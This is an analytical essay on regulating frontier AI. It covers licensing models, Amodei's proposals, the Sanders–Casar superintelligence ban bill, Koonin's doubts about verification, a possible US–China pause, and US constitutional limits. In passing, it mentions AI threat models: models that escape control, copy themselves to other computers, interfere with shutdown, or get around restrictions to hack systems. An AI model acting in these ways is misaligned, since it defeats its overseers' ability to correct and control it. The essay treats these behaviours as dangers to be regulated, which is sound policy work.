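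Nuclear licensing is the best comparison for loss of control, because a model, like a reactor, can do damage before it has any customers. Requiring separate permissions to train a model and to run it would cover internal deployment, which a licence to release would not. Aviation is a better comparison for copying, since a company can run thousands of identical copies of a model once a regulator has approved it. But customers often retrain or modify models, whereas airlines can't redesign their aircraft.

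For now, Amodei prefers to compare AI to aviation. In his earlier essay, he called for compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He thinks the most powerful systems may eventually be more like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon, and would then need stricter rules.

Any licensing office would struggle to keep pace with AI development. According to Amodei, a new medicine typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process. In that time, a company that developed a new generation of models every 120 days would go through more than 20, so a licence that took as long would in effect be a ban. An office that had to decide within a few weeks would need staff who already knew the company's work well, which is one reason to have evaluators inside the company.

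The office would also need to know what to look for. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge how dangerous a model might become. In their view, case-by-case approval could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This objection is strong against a licence that certifies a model as safe, but weaker against one that requires particular precautions, because an inspector can check whether a company has isolated its agents and can shut them down. Regulators could enforce the second kind of licence with the knowledge they have now, though it would give less assurance of safety.

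Licensing also gives considerable power to whoever issues the licences. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The complaint isn't quite fair, because Amodei had earlier asked for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic's draft includes one such safeguard by requiring a judge's approval, though this would slow the response to an emergency.

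### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had established rules and a review process.

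The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Their announcement, in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". A system that only equalled people would meet the first test but not the second. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

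Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same threshold to impose stricter duties, but here it would determine who may build a model at all. The pause would last at least until the government had set up the new department, however long that took.

After the pause, companies would need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute the covered models, and its approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Casar says the bill would also immediately halt AI's capacity to replace humans in developing new AI, which Amodei would only slow down.

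People who recklessly broke the law, including certain company decision-makers, could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could seize assets connected with a violation, and a company could face what the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", which means being forced to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A large company could treat California's $1 million fine as a business expense, but not these penalties.

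Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee when Democrats won both chambers in November. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it even if it passed.

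### Whether one country can control development

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks the law cannot deliver this kind of restraint. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he accepts that a country can regulate how people use AI within its borders, but argues that no country can control which AI systems exist in the world.

Koonin's first reason is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant and measure the material inside it. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but screening DNA orders can catch some attempts, and a government planning an attack might reveal itself by vaccinating its own people. Koonin thinks AI development leaves no such trace. From outside, a computer cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks like one forecasting the weather. He says a determined developer needs only a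 credit card and a cloud account.

Koonin's argument is convincing for smaller models. Training the model in his example on 10 trillion text fragments would take about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause. A run of 10²⁶ operations is much harder to hide. It would occupy ten thousand chips for 289 days and, at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, cost about $139 million. The company renting out the chips would surely know about it. Mark and Scher suggest that chips could be the fissile material of the future. But Koonin's argument will be stronger if better methods let developers train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

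His second reason is national self-interest. Countries signed climate agreements and then missed or revised their targets when cutting emissions became expensive. He expects a greater temptation to cheat on an AI agreement, because AI offers military as well as economic advantages. Democracies would mostly comply, and do so openly, while authoritarian states could hide what they were doing. His third reason is that people would miss the benefits. Most citizens lose little when their country gives up nuclear weapons, but doctors, farmers and software developers would all press a government to end a long pause on AI.

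Koonin nevertheless wants some rules on developers. He would require frontier companies in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, test results and incidents, and to share them confidentially with a government body. He also likes the idea of supervisors who can require a company to fix problems early. He therefore objects mainly to expecting American law to control the whole world, and far less to restraining American companies. OpenAI carried out its July tests in the United States, so a purely American rule could have covered them.

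### Whether rivals would stop

A company that delays a model on its own can fall behind its competitors. While Anthropic was postponing its next model, Google released four frontier models in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker. A national law that made both companies wait would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't bind a company in China.

Amodei reportedly thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead were 270 days and a waiting period delayed each American generation by 45 days, Chinese companies that kept to their present pace would catch up after six generations, or after three if each delay lasted the full 90 days. In practice, slowing the leading companies may also slow their followers, who learn from the leaders' published work and sometimes train models on the output of the leaders' models. The Indian Express reports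 that Amodei wants stronger measures against unauthorised copying of this kind, as well as restrictions on sending advanced chips to China. These measures might preserve some of the lead while American companies waited.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first concerns what rivals would do. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has ways to manage competition with China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause if every relevant country and company joined it, which would show whether Amodei opposes a pause in itself or mainly thinks one is impossible.

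The usual argument against a joint pause is that, even if possible in principle, it would not last, because the United States and China are, as Mint puts it, desperately afraid of falling behind each other. But a country that is afraid of losing a race may also be glad to call it off if it can check that the other side has stopped too. In a paper that Koonin discusses, the historian Niall Ferguson draws on the history of nuclear arms control to argue for a rapid détente between the two countries, based on limits to AI.

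For such an agreement to last, inspectors would have to discover cheating before the cheater benefits. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 289 days on ten thousand chips, which is how long inspectors would have to find it. On a hundred thousand chips it would take only 29 days, but a cluster of that size is much harder to hide. A pause on the largest training runs therefore looks technically feasible if both countries let outsiders count their advanced chips and inspect their data centres. The political obstacle is much greater. So far the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires far less of them than opening their data centres to each other.

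Koonin would start with narrower agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. Countries would give up little by signing these, so they might keep to them. But an agreement about weapons would not stop a company from building a system that it couldn't control.

### Defining what the law forbids

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill's sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having the traits they would ban. Their announcement says that existing models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research on smarter AI. Tom's Guide replies that the bill would not automatically prohibit every current chatbot. That seems right, but the reply doesn't specify which systems would be banned.

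Applying the phrase "most domains" requires a list of domains, and "human" performance could mean that of an ordinary adult, a typical professional or the world's leading expert. Suppose a court lists ten domains, and a model outperforms a typical professional in seven but the leading expert in only three. The model would be superintelligent by the professional standard but not by the expert one. An executive who could go to prison needs to know which standard applies, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to understand what it forbids. Limiting prison to reckless violations would protect someone who made an honest mistake, but it would not make the definition clearer.

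The other half of the definition is even harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to infer that ability from smaller signs, such as a model copying itself to other computers or interfering with attempts to shut it down.

The bill's supporters can reply that the department would rely mainly on the licensing rules. If a model needs authorisation before training, the department can refuse it on the evidence of earlier models, without deciding whether the new one would count as superintelligent. The ban would then matter mainly for companies that ignored the department. Congress could also require the department to publish its tests and give companies rulings in advance, as tax authorities sometimes do. These changes would make the law clearer but leave more of the decision to officials.

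### Constitutional limits in the United States

Some AI research is a form of speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Mark and Scher examined how courts might treat secrecy orders for dangerous research and a requirement that models get government approval. They favour both in principle, but expect secrecy orders to face much more trouble in court.

Mark and Scher think the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces. The law on software remains unsettled. In the 1990s a researcher, Bernstein, challenged a rule that required a licence to export encryption software he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that his work was speech, but the case never produced a binding precedent. Even if a court decided that a model was protected, Mark and Scher think it would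 probably accept a licensing system with fair procedures for the companies. Amodei's waiting period might be even easier to defend, since it restricts what a company does with a model and leaves its researchers free to publish.

The president probably couldn't create a licensing system without Congress, because under the major questions doctrine a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. Koonin notes that Trump's June 2026 order makes sharing models with federal evaluators voluntary and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Even with that authority, an agency might write its rules too slowly to keep up with AI, which Mark and Scher consider the largest obstacle to approval rules. They also want the law to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Otherwise, a company that had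 spent $1 billion on training before the agency refused permission could argue that the government had treated it unfairly.

The precedent for secrecy orders is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts sensitive nuclear research. Scientific secrecy has sometimes been effective. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

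Stopping researchers from publishing is a prior restraint, which courts presume is unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. It might be able to show this for instructions that let anyone build a weapon. A paper on a cheaper way to train models would be much harder to suppress, because any catastrophe would depend on what other people built with the method, perhaps years later.
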